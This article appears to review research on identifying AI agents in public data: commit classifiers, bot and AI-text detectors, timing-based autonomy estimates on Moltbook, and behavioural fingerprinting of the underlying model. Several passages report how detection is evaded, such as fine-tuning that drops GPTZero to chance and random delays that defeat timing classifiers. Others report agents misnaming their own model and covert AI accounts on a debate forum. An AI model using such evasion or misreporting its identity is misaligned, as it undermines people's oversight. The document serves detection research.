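The classifier with an AUC of 0.859 had a precision of only 0.332. In 1,000 typical commits, 59 would be by agents. The classifier would flag about 88 commits, 29 by agents and 59 by people, and miss the other 30 agent commits. Flagging only the highest-scoring commits didn't solve the problem. Among the 1% of commits that the 32-feature classifier scored highest, 32% were by agents, and these were only 5% of all agent commits.

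Most of the signal came from the length of the message and the size of the change. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A classifier given only the number of words in the message and the numbers of changed lines and files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as that of the classifier with 32 features. The best classifier's AUC fell to 0.716 when it used only the code.

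Horikawa and colleagues then paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository, programming language and month, matching them on message length and size of change. For Claude Code, the AUC of the 32-feature classifier fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to guessing, and that of the word-based classifier fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot's commits were easier than Claude Code's to tell from the paired human ones, with AUCs of 0.692 for the 32-feature classifier and 0.737 for the word-based one.

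Matching on length discards a real difference between agents and people, but length is easy to change. A user can tell Claude Code to write one-line messages, and some people write long ones. A classifier that depends on length will miss the agent's short messages and wrongly flag the long ones written by people.

The matched comparison also shows that a classifier can easily rely on declarations left in the text. When the researchers kept co-author trailers and "Initial plan" lines, the AUC for Copilot on matched commits rose from 0.737 to 0.907. Ghaleb treats "Initial plan" as a habit that identifies Copilot, while Horikawa and colleagues treat it as a leftover signature. Treating it as a signature is safer for a study of unsigned commits, because the line comes from Copilot's workflow and can disappear when that workflow changes.

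OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, was given 16 labelled examples and had an AUC of 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits, compared with 0.783 for the 32-feature classifier. The difference was within the margin of error.

Classifiers did worse still on agents missing from their training data. When the researchers removed Claude Code and every repository it appeared in from training, the word-based classifier's AUC for Claude Code was 0.524. The 32-feature classifier had an AUC of 0.702, but at the threshold chosen with the known agents it detected only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. AUCs for Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules were higher, at 0.89 or more with the 32-feature classifier, but these three agents had few commits to test.

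### Why the headline figures differ

| | Ghaleb, January | Ghaleb, AgenTag | Horikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which of five agents? | Which of five agents? Agent or person? | Agent or person? |
| Unit | Pull request | Pull request | Commit |
| Agents' own marks | Left in | Removed | Removed |
| Share of agents in the agent-or-person test | – | 50% | 5.9% |
| Same repository in training and test | Allowed | Allowed in the main tests | Not allowed |
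| Main results | Weighted F1 of 0.97 | Weighted F1 of 0.96 for naming the agent; F1 of 0.89 for agent or person | AUC of 0.859, precision of 0.332 |

The first two results, 0.96 and 0.97, come from an easier task than the October study's, because every pull request came from one of five known agents. A pull request also has more text than a commit, with a title, a description and often several commit messages.

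Class balance explains much of the remaining gap. If half the commits were by agents, the best October classifier would have a precision of about 89% at the same error rates. On a balanced sample, the October classifiers reached a weighted F1 of up to 0.780, close to the 0.769 that AgenTag achieved with commit messages. The October study found agents little harder to recognise than AgenTag did, but it also reported how classifiers perform when agents are rare.

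Weighted F1 can hide a high rate of incorrect flags. On the full October test set, the best classifier had a weighted F1 of 0.919 even though two thirds of its flags were wrong. Labelling every commit as human would have scored about 0.91.

### Agents and people both change

A classifier can also lose accuracy as agents change. Horikawa and colleagues trained one on commits from June 2025 and applied it unchanged to each later month. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The drop coincided with the temporary decline in "Initial plan" lines and similar template text.

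Retraining sometimes helps. For Claude Code, the word-based classifier trained on June 2025 data had an AUC of 0.631 by August 2026, and training on data through July 2026 raised it to 0.801. For Copilot, more training data made no clear difference.

A fixed threshold causes a separate problem. With the threshold set in June 2025, the 32-feature classifier never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month. Its precision rose from 2.8% to 32%, but mainly because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, so more of the flagged commits were Claude Code's by chance.

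People's commits changed too. Horikawa and colleagues compared human commits in the same repositories from 2020–21, 2023–24 and 2025–26. The median message grew slightly, from 7 words to 8 and then 9, and the increase was consistent across repositories. Code changes also got larger, mostly in the last period. Messages were already getting longer before the first coding agent in the study appeared, so unsigned agent commits miscounted as human cannot explain the whole trend. People may be using AI assistants to write their messages, or copying the style they see around them.

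This makes old human data a poor comparison group. A classifier trained on them learns the difference between two periods as well as the difference between agents and people. When Horikawa and colleagues used human commits from 2023–24 as the comparison group, the AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.841, but that gain would not help someone sort current commits. Old data do have the advantage that they cannot contain undeclared agent work, and Ghaleb lists datasets from before the arrival of agents as one way to avoid mislabelled human work. Recent human data contain some undeclared agent work, but they come from the period under study.

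None of these tests directly measures how well a classifier finds undeclared agents, because the test commits originally had signatures, which the researchers removed. Someone who removes the signature before publishing a commit may also shorten the message or edit the code.

### What social-bot classifiers measure

Detection research has a longer history on social platforms. Social-bot classifiers usually combine information about an account's profile, history, text, timing and follower network. They are built to detect automated accounts, a broader category than AI-agent accounts.

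For *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots and sorted them into 18 types, including moderation tools, information services and joke accounts. Most of these accounts are long-lived and helpful, partly because covert bots often disappear before enough users have voted on them. Some posted text from GPT-2, an early language model, as far back as 2020. A classifier trained on these labels would find Reddit's traditional bots but could easily overlook an agent that takes part in ordinary discussion.

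An account's profile is often more useful than its text for detecting bots. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared profile and text features on 2,432 Twitter accounts with hand-checked labels. Profile features such as account age, follower counts and verification gave an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for text features. When Katyal rewrote the bots' posts to have as few links and hashtags as people's posts, the AUC for text fell further, while that for account history barely changed.

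That is reassuring only for agents with bot-like accounts. The bots in this sample were on average almost 1,000 days younger than the human accounts, and 1% of the bots were verified, compared with 46% of the human accounts. An agent that posts through its owner's ten-year-old account would have the owner's history. Katyal imitated a language model's rewriting with fixed rules and tested no accounts run by a model.

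Social-bot classifiers have performed very differently in tests on accounts driven by language models. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) applied Botometer, the best-known of these classifiers, to a network of Twitter accounts run with ChatGPT. Botometer uses more than 1,000 features, but it gave the accounts scores near zero, which meant they looked human. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that the F1 of two other classifiers fell by only 0.03 to 0.05 on accounts driven by language models.

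A more recent comparison suggests that detection results depend heavily on the choice of classifier and dataset. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven existing detectors on two datasets. Fox8-23 has 1,140 accounts run with language models and 1,140 human accounts, while BotSim-24 has bots from a simulation. On BotSim-24, F1 ranged from 0.17 to 0.97. Two detectors scored 0.67 by labelling nearly every account as a bot.

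TRACE-Bot, which combines profiles, posting sequences and the output of AI-text detectors, had an F1 of about 0.98 on both Fox8-23 and BotSim-24. A version that used only profile data did just as well on Fox8-23 and slightly better on BotSim-24, with 0.99. With only posts, the F1 fell to 0.84 and 0.80 respectively. The profiles may be easy to separate for reasons that have little to do with agents, since the human accounts in Fox8-23 came from several older collections and the bot profiles in BotSim-24 were invented for a simulation.

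The Fox8-23 dataset appears to come from the same network that Botometer missed. The researchers had found those accounts because the accounts accidentally posted messages that gave them away. A detector's good score on this dataset is therefore evidence that it can detect accounts run by careless operators in 2023, but it may not detect a well-run agent account today.

### Detecting AI-written text

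AI-text detectors examine only the words. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others learn from labelled examples.

Short posts give detectors little text to analyse. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated about 505,000 posts on eleven controversial topics and compared them with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022. The commercial detector GPTZero classified 94.5% of posts correctly when the AI-written ones came from GPT-4o with a simple prompt. After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on 2,000 real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than chance. The training took between ten minutes and three hours and cost at most $26 per model.

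A detector trained on the retrained model's output reached 72%, but field researchers would rarely have such examples. Human readers also did poorly, with 61% accuracy on the ordinary posts and 54% on the retrained model's. The models date from 2024, and longer texts should be easier to classify, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents on other platforms.

Agents can be hard to recognise from longer comments too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) scored 223,775 Reddit comments and found that Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector, could reliably recognise only GPT-4o of the models tested. A search with this detector could miss agents that run on other models.

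Covert accounts have also operated among attentive readers. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 comments from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025, and themselves told the moderators after the experiment had ended.

### Why AI-written text does not identify an agent

A field researcher wants to know whether an AI agent posted a text, but even a perfect text detector would show only that a language model composed it. An AI agent, in the sense used here, also chooses to post the text and carries that out. A person can ask a chatbot for a reply and paste it into Reddit. A simple script can request a paragraph from a model every hour and publish it, with no model deciding what to do. Conversely, an agent can post text that its owner wrote.

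When people post text written by chatbots, even a perfect detector of such text will be imprecise at finding agents. Suppose a forum has 10 agents and 990 people, and a fifth of the people post text from a chatbot. The detector will flag all 10 agents and 198 people, so fewer than 5% of the flagged accounts will be agents. If more people start using chatbots to write, the number of flagged accounts will rise even if the number of agents stays the same.

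Some studies categorise text by whether an LLM helped write it, without claiming that software posted it. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), for example, uses the label "LLM-assisted" for Reddit comments with a low "human probability" score. The paper describes its threshold as the 30th percentile of the score. Taken literally, this would label 30% of comments as assisted in any sample, including one from before ChatGPT.

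Moltbook has the reverse problem, because people there have a reason to sound like machines. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* classified 117 posts as AI-written, 7 as mixed and 8 as human. The 8 "human" posts attracted about 42% of the comments, which the company takes as a sign that people drive much of the discussion. But GPTZero had no independent record of who wrote the posts. If its detector mistook 6% of AI-written posts for human ones, it would label about 8 posts as human even if AI had written the whole sample. GPTZero also acknowledges that some of the AI-written posts could come from people who used ChatGPT to pass as agents.

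Comparing Moltbook with a human platform doesn't settle whether agents can be recognised from their text. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that Moltbook posts contained far fewer emotional words than Reddit posts in communities with the same names. They had no data on models, prompts or autonomy, and say the patterns may reflect the operators as well as the agents. A classifier trained on the two sites would also learn their different topics and customs, and might label a Reddit user as an agent for writing like a Moltbook member.

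Posting volume can help show that an account is automated when its text does not. The most active account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 Moltbook posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, day and night. No person types at that rate for two weeks, so software must have done the posting, but it could have been a script rather than an agent. The paper therefore limits its findings to agent-like text and makes no claim about whether people or machines produced it.

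## Is an agent account acting on its own or under a person's direction?

Even when an account clearly runs on software, its owner may decide what it posts. The owner can write a post and tell the agent to publish it, or bypass the agent and publish through the platform's programming interface (API) with the agent's key. An AI agent, by definition, works with limited human direction at each step, so an account whose owner dictates every post is not really an agent's account. Researchers who overlook this will attribute the owner's ideas to the model.

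### How direction reaches an agent on Moltbook

Moltbook is the main test case because it is meant for agents and most of its content is public. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic-based communities. By 29 March it reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*. In its first few days, accounts announced a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and many people took them as signs that AI systems had developed ideas of their own.

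Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how a typical agent takes part in Moltbook. The owner runs OpenClaw on a computer and installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions. OpenClaw's scheduler wakes the agent at regular intervals, known as heartbeats. At each one, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook, reads the feed, and may comment or post.

Owners can message an agent at any time and tell it to post. They can also influence it less directly by describing its personality, beliefs and interests in a file called SOUL.md. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a "programmable persona", though some owners give their agents much more latitude than others. The owner may not have written the whole file, since *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that agents with the right permissions can edit their own.

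It is also unclear how often people post without the agent at all. People cannot write posts themselves, according to documentation cited in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). But Li points out that anyone with an agent's API key could post in its name, and the exposed database briefly let outsiders do so for any agent.

A post can therefore be directed in one respect and not in another:

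| Case | Who or what chose the moment? | The topic? | The words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wakes on schedule with loose instructions | Scheduler | Model | Model |
| The agent wakes on schedule and uses a topic that Moltbook suggests | Scheduler | Platform | Model |
| The agent wakes on schedule with a detailed SOUL.md | Scheduler | Mostly the owner | Model |
| The owner tells the agent to check Moltbook now | Owner | Model | Model |
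| The owner dictates a post | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| The owner writes a post and schedules it for later | Scheduler | Owner | Owner |

### Li's timing method

The best-known attempt to separate autonomous from human-directed accounts uses only the times of their posts. Li reasons that an agent on a schedule will post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments will disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

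coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The standard deviation is the typical distance of the gaps from their mean. If an account's four gaps are all 4 hours, the coefficient is 0. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still 4 hours but the coefficient is 1.3.

Li classifies an account as autonomous if its coefficient is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1.0, and mixed if it is in between. The method excludes comments because agents can reply at once when another account mentions them. It also requires at least five posts per account, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had that many. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 29.9% as mixed and 54.8% as human-influenced. The human-influenced accounts make up only about one in ten of all the accounts in the study.

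Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each, and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence that autonomous accounts rarely start viral themes, because only four of the six accounts had a timing label. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

### Why an autonomous agent can look irregular

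An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule will not necessarily post on one, because it may find nothing worth posting. Suppose it posts with probability q each time it wakes. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/q and a standard deviation of √(1 − q)/q, so:

coefficient of variation = √(1 − q)

The time between an agent's scheduled wakings doesn't affect the coefficient. An agent that posts at 30% of its wakings has a coefficient of 0.84, which falls under "mixed" by Li's thresholds even though nobody has intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than 75% of its wakings.

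In this simple model, the coefficient stays below 1.0 in the long run, but ordinary complications can raise it above that. For example, OpenClaw often runs on the owner's machine, so the agent stops posting when the machine is off. If an agent posts every 30 minutes while a laptop is on for eight hours a day, its coefficient is about 2.6.

The check-in schedule also changed during Li's two weeks of data. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that on 5 February the platform told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that posted at every check-in for five days before the change and five days after would have a coefficient of 1.24, so Li would label it human-influenced even though it had followed the platform's instructions exactly.

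The accounts that Li labels autonomous don't fit a four-hour schedule very well either. Their median rate was 11.3 posts a day, while an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time makes only six. Many of them must have followed a faster schedule, or a script unrelated to the heartbeat.

Regular timing is good evidence that an account's posts are scheduled, but not that a model chose their content. A simple script can publish human-written text every four hours, and a person who posts at about nine each morning also has a coefficient of variation close to zero. Li accepts that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but argues that this would limit their flexibility.

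Zerhoudi and colleagues instead attribute irregular timing to software working in bursts. They calculated the coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still posting or commenting near the end of their study. It was above 0.7 for 99 of them, but their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers' conclusion seems right, since no person acts that fast. Their sample was unusual and included comments, but it shows that a script can also produce a high coefficient.

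### The shutdown as a check

Li did not know the true status of any account, so relied on an interruption to the platform. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that the shutdown lasted 44 hours and that human-influenced accounts returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

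The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in the main results, because both are supposed to be the overall share of accounts with irregular timing. The lower figure matches the first version of Li's paper, dated 7 February, in which 2,877 of 7,807 classifiable accounts had a coefficient above 1.0. The second version, dated 12 February, has more days of data, leaves out comments and requires five posts instead of three. These changes raised the overall share to 54.8%, but the figures in the shutdown comparison, including the test statistic, did not change. The 87.7% would also have to be recalculated before it could be compared with the new share.

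A more basic problem is that the shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular, because an account that posted before it and soon after it has one very long gap. An agent that otherwise posts exactly every four hours, with 18 such gaps and one of 44 hours, has a coefficient of variation of 1.46. It would need at least 77 four-hour gaps, or almost 13 days of posting, to fall below 1.0, but only about 73 fit into two weeks after subtracting the shutdown.

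Li's methods section describes removing gaps shorter than one second, but not the gap left by the shutdown. Accounts that returned early could therefore look irregular simply because their records contain that gap. The overall figure includes accounts that left before the shutdown or joined after it, whose records have no such gap.

Li's account of who returned first is also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the second version, Li reports that 47.9% of accounts were autonomous from 3 to 6 February, up from 9.2% just before, and attributes the increase to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators did. This is the reverse of the shutdown finding. Neither order would prove much, because every agent needed its owner's help to return after the reset.

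Li's dates for the shutdown are also doubtful. Li says it lasted about 68 hours, from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February. But Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed an archive in which comments stop on the morning of 31 January, resume early on 2 February and then continue for 63.5 hours without a significant break. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* confirms that the site temporarily went offline and reset its keys, but if the shutdown ended earlier than Li states, the accounts in the "first six hours" had already had a day or more to return.

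The shutdown cannot explain all the irregularity. The posts Luo and colleagues collected end on 2 February, before Li's restart, and about half of the agents with enough posts already had coefficients above 1.0. Many Moltbook accounts do post irregularly, but that could be due to their owners, their computers or the agents' own choices.

### Agreement that disappeared

The two versions of Li's paper also differ on whether other evidence supports the timing labels. In the first version, 18.3% of the most regular accounts and 28.5% of the most irregular ones had owners with no followers on Twitter/X. Irregular accounts' posts also scored higher on signs of human influence, such as promotion. Li presented these results as confirmation that the method worked.

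In the second version, neither content nor ownership had a statistically significant association with timing. Li now interprets this as a sign that the three signals capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, and the second version also measured content more crudely, by matching keywords. But if agreement between the signals counted as support for the method in the first version, the lack of agreement in the second should count against it. The original associations were weak in any case, with the one for ownership at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

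### Other estimates from the same platform

Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on Twitter/X, and needed to know whether people were secretly writing as some of the agents. They applied Li's upper threshold and also a second test with four warning signs:

- less than 10% of posts between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time
- a silence of more than 12 hours
- an unusually uneven spread of posts over the hours
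- more than 90% of posts at a weekend

An agent with at least three of these signs counted as possibly human-controlled. This test also has weaknesses. It assumes that owners sleep on American time, and because the data cover only one week, an agent that joined on Saturday 31 January could meet the weekend condition just by being new.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a third estimate, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures, but does not state an exact rule.

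| Study and rule | Share with possible human direction |
|---|---|
| Li, second version: coefficient above 1.0 | 54.8% of accounts with five or more posts |
| Luo and colleagues: coefficient above 1.0 | 20.1% of all agents in the sample; 51% of those with three or more posts |
| Luo and colleagues: at least three of four warning signs | 8.8% of all agents in the sample; 22% of those with three or more posts |
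| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*: patterns and disclosures | 15–20% of active posters |

The estimates differ partly because they use different denominators. Luo and colleagues report their shares out of all 10,659 agents, although only 4,197 had enough posts for either test. Among those 4,197, Li's threshold gives almost the same result as in Li's own study. But even on the same agents, one test flags more than twice as many as the other, and without true labels nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

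Luo and colleagues' main finding is that agents resemble their owners slightly in topics, mood and style, and removing the flagged agents barely changed it. They take this as reassurance that the resemblance did not come from people secretly writing the posts. It could also mean that the tests are poor at detecting such people, since agents whose owners write their posts should resemble those owners most.

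The resemblance also appears among agents with no public description of their personality. Luo and colleagues suggest that agents pick up their owners' habits from conversations and files during everyday use. If so, owners can shape what an agent posts without instructing it about Moltbook.

Daily rhythms don't show whether an agent is acting on its own either. Luo and colleagues found that posts were spread almost evenly over 24 hours, as expected from machines, but owners in many time zones could together produce the same pattern. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined the 20 most active agents individually and found that none was evenly active, and that several did most of their posting and commenting within two to six hours of the day. Eziz tested for a shared four-hour rhythm and found almost none, but the test would miss such a rhythm if agents started at different times.

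### What can be known about a single post

*Behind the Prompt* argues that no method can determine from public data whether an agent produced an individual post by itself or at its owner's direction. For any post an agent might produce by itself, the owner could have written a private instruction that leads to the same text, in the same community, at the same time. Outsiders cannot see whether such an instruction exists, so they cannot rule out either explanation.

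This argument, which the paper calls a conjecture, rules out certainty about whether a person directed a post, but one explanation can still be more likely than the other. An owner could have ordered each of 5,000 routine replies individually, but few people would. The paper allows one kind of partial evidence, which is response speed. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the response was probably autonomous. A slow response isn't evidence either way, and even a fast one may follow a standing instruction to comment on all news about a subject.

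The line between an agent acting on its own and acting under a person's direction is blurred even for people who can see everything their agents do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied OpenClaw agents run by its own researchers and found that the agents rarely acted on a schedule and usually asked for detailed instructions. In most actions that looked autonomous, a person had noticed a failure, restarted a job or triggered a heartbeat by hand. An upgrade on 10 February fixed part of the problem.

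When a person triggers an agent's heartbeat manually, that person decides when the agent acts, but the model may determine everything else. Li's method would tend to count the account as human-influenced, though a reader interested in the ideas in its posts would reasonably attribute those ideas to the model.

It is better to assess autonomy for each action than for the account as a whole, and to treat it as a matter of degree. An account can publish an advertisement that a person dictated and, a few hours later, a post that the model chose, so a single label for the account would be wrong about one of them. Researchers studying whether agents invent shared beliefs also need to know who chose the topic and the words, while those measuring how much traffic agents create without supervision need to know who chose when to act.

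Researchers can rarely fill in these details for each post from public data alone. They can still describe accounts as "regular" or "irregular", which is what the coefficient measures, and separately report any signs of who chose the content. Direction may also come from the platform itself. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Before the breach, 17.2% of the posts and comments in Li's data used phrases such as "my human", which may reflect that instruction rather than a custom that agents developed among themselves.

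## Can behaviour reveal which model an agent runs on?

Where a model did choose an account's topics and words, a researcher may want to know which model it was. The product is usually easier to identify than the model, because the model acts through a harness, and the harness's code sets many of the patterns in the log. The harness also determines what the model sees of a page and which actions it can choose.

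The model affects the trace only through its choices, such as which link to open, and the time it takes to make them. Both vary from run to run, within limits set by the harness. If an operator swapped the model inside Browser Use, the harness's rapid keystrokes would probably stay the same.

### Fourteen models in one harness

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, through a single harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks from four sets. Two sets had questions to answer from Wikipedia, and two had products to find on Amazon. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, with their times.

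The researchers turned each visit into 41 features, such as the average gap between clicks, the spread of click positions and how far down the page the agent scrolled. They left out network addresses and browser attributes. They trained the classifier on half of the tasks in each set and tested it on a quarter held out from training.

The paper's headline F1 of 0.96 is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. Macro F1 across all 14 models ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 depending on the task set, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 between 0.66 and 0.75. Identifying only the model family raised the average F1 slightly, to between 0.75 and 0.81, but six of the ten families contained just one model.

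Accuracy fell as the list of candidate models grew, from a macro F1 of about 0.97 with two models to about 0.75 with all 14, and a real site may receive visits from many more. The classifier also needed long visits, with a macro F1 of 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Much of the information that distinguished the models came from timing features, which are easily disrupted. Random delays between actions sharply lowered the score of a classifier that had not been trained on them, though retraining on delayed visits largely restored it.

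The test included only visits already known to come from agents. On a real site, the method would also assign a model to any people or ordinary bots that an earlier step had mislabelled as agents.

### A change of harness, task or site

Lugoloobi and colleagues then ran six of the models through a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. The classifier worked about equally well on either harness when it was trained and tested on the same one. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, it did no better than guessing, which would score about 0.17 with six models. Training on visits from both harnesses restored most of the accuracy.

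| Training and test visits | Models | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same harness, same task set | 14 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Same harness and site, different task set | 14 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Same harness, different site | 14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Same harness, smaller group of models | 6 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Different harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Both harnesses in the training data | 6 | 0.74–0.81 |

The classifier had therefore learned how each model behaves in a particular harness on a particular site. Its F1 for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on one of two sets of Wikipedia questions was 0.97 when it was trained on visits from the same set and 0.02 when it was trained on visits from the other.

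The pooled result is useful only to researchers who can collect labelled visits from every harness that reaches their site. Researchers can do this for public products, but not for a harness an operator wrote for private use.

The problem is also easy to miss in field data, because products tend to run on particular models. If every GPT visit in the training data came through ChatGPT Agent, a classifier could label GPT visits correctly just by recognising the product. It would then fail on GPT in any other harness. A convincing test needs the same model in several harnesses and several models in the same harness.

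### Models outside the training data

The results so far come from closed-set tests. For an open-set test, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed each model in turn from the training data and checked whether the classifier's scores separated that model's visits from those of the 13 models left in the training data. For most models the AUC was above 0.60, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

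Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but among the hardest to flag as unknown when it had not. Its AUC was 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four task sets. An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier tended to score Seed's visits as more familiar than visits by models it had been trained on. GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set.

A high closed-set score is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle a model absent from its training data. A model is easy to identify when its training examples differ clearly from those of the other candidates. Without those examples, the classifier has no boundary around that model's behaviour and may place it well within the region it assigns to another model.

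### Test tasks for coding agents

Researchers get stronger evidence when they can choose the agent's tasks. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a system that checks whether a paid service supplies the model it advertises. LIDAR gives a coding agent three small repair jobs, each in two versions. In one job, the test command fails the first time with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent retries at once or looks for the cause. In another, one of the project's tests contradicts the instructions.

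Models behave differently even on a trivial repair. In one round, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests.

Across 24 models, a LIDAR fingerprint combining all six runs identified the right model 91% of the time in the OpenCode harness, 96% in mini-swe-agent and 99% in OpenHands. The researchers built separate reference fingerprints for each harness and did not test the method on an unfamiliar harness.

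They also ran an open-set test with 16 known models and four unknown ones. LIDAR accepted and correctly identified 71% to 76% of the fingerprints from known models. It wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of those from unknown models to a known model. The test was fairly favourable because they had already used four other unknown models to prepare LIDAR, and the final four all came from known model families.

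### Recognising agents from existing records

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) used existing public records of ten coding agents working on SWE-bench, a standard collection of real software problems. Oderinwale converted each record into a sequence of actions such as "read file", "edit" and "run test". A classifier identified the right agent for 85.7% of the records, compared with 11.1% by chance. (The chance figure corresponds to nine agents, although the paper lists ten.) Accuracy was almost the same on problems absent from the training data, so the classifier had not simply memorised the problems.

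But an "agent" in this study is a model together with its harness. Three of the ten agents each had a harness that no other agent used, so the classifier could recognise them from the harness alone. It was nearly perfect on agents whose harness follows a fixed procedure. Its F1 scores were only 0.20 to 0.30 for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a harness.

Oderinwale also measured how far agents' habits differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference between Claude 3.5 in two harnesses was 0.53, about the same as between two generations of one model family (0.52). One of the harnesses, Agentless, follows a fixed routine, so this is an extreme comparison. Most of the models are also old, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

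### Why a field study can rarely probe

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls fingerprinting active when the investigator can send queries to the model, passive when the investigator sees only its responses to queries someone else chose, and blind when even the responses are hidden and only the effects of the agent's actions are visible. LIDAR is active, whereas a study of platform logs is passive and largely blind.

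Probing would often change what the study is about. On Moltbook, a test question would be a public post. The agent might answer it, other agents might join in, and the exchange might stay in the agent's memory and influence later posts. A researcher studying how agents treat one another would then be measuring a conversation the researcher had started. Probes also cost the operator money, and an operator who notices them may change the agent's settings.

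LIDAR's method would be hard to apply to a stranger's agent because it needs six fresh sessions in a harness that the investigator controls. Asking the agent which model it runs on is easier but unreliable. When Pasquini and colleagues had services ask agents this question, the agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. Many of the false names belonged to retired models, and 13 of the 15 models tested gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once.

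### What the logs contain

Ordinary logs hold only part of the evidence that these methods use.

| Log | Traces of the model's choices | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log | Pages requested, their order and times | Clicks, scrolling and what the model wrote to itself |
| In-page events | Clicks, scrolls, typing and their times | Any visit that did not run the page's scripts |
| Code repository | Final code, commit messages, discussion | Most commands, failed attempts and checks before the commit |
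| Social platform | Posts, comments, votes and their times | What the agent read and decided not to answer |

The gap is widest for coding agents, because a commit does not show whether the agent reread the file or how it reacted to a failed test. Most of LIDAR's features would therefore be unavailable. On websites, the features in *Known By Their Actions* require a tracking script and fairly long visits, which would rule out most of the coding agents in Borysenko's server test. On social and code platforms, the text itself is usually the fullest evidence about the model.

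### Naming the model from its text

In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat systems had written a text. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), it was right 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% of the time after the words were shuffled. Formatting alone, such as headings and lists, was enough for 73.1% accuracy. Much of the signal therefore came from vocabulary and layout, which an operator's instructions can easily change.

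Accuracy is lower in harder tests. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared eight models from different families and identified the right one for 81% of responses. Accuracy fell to 72% after another model paraphrased the responses, and to 56% when the researchers also removed formatting, punctuation and the opening and closing words. When the task was to distinguish two models from Meta's Llama family, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72% across pairs, while guessing would give 50%.

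The type of writing mattered even more. The classifier identified the right model for 95% of arguments and advice, but only 36% of rewritten passages and 39% of texts that combined given sources. An agent that mostly summarises other people's articles may therefore be much harder to match to a model than one that gives its own opinions.

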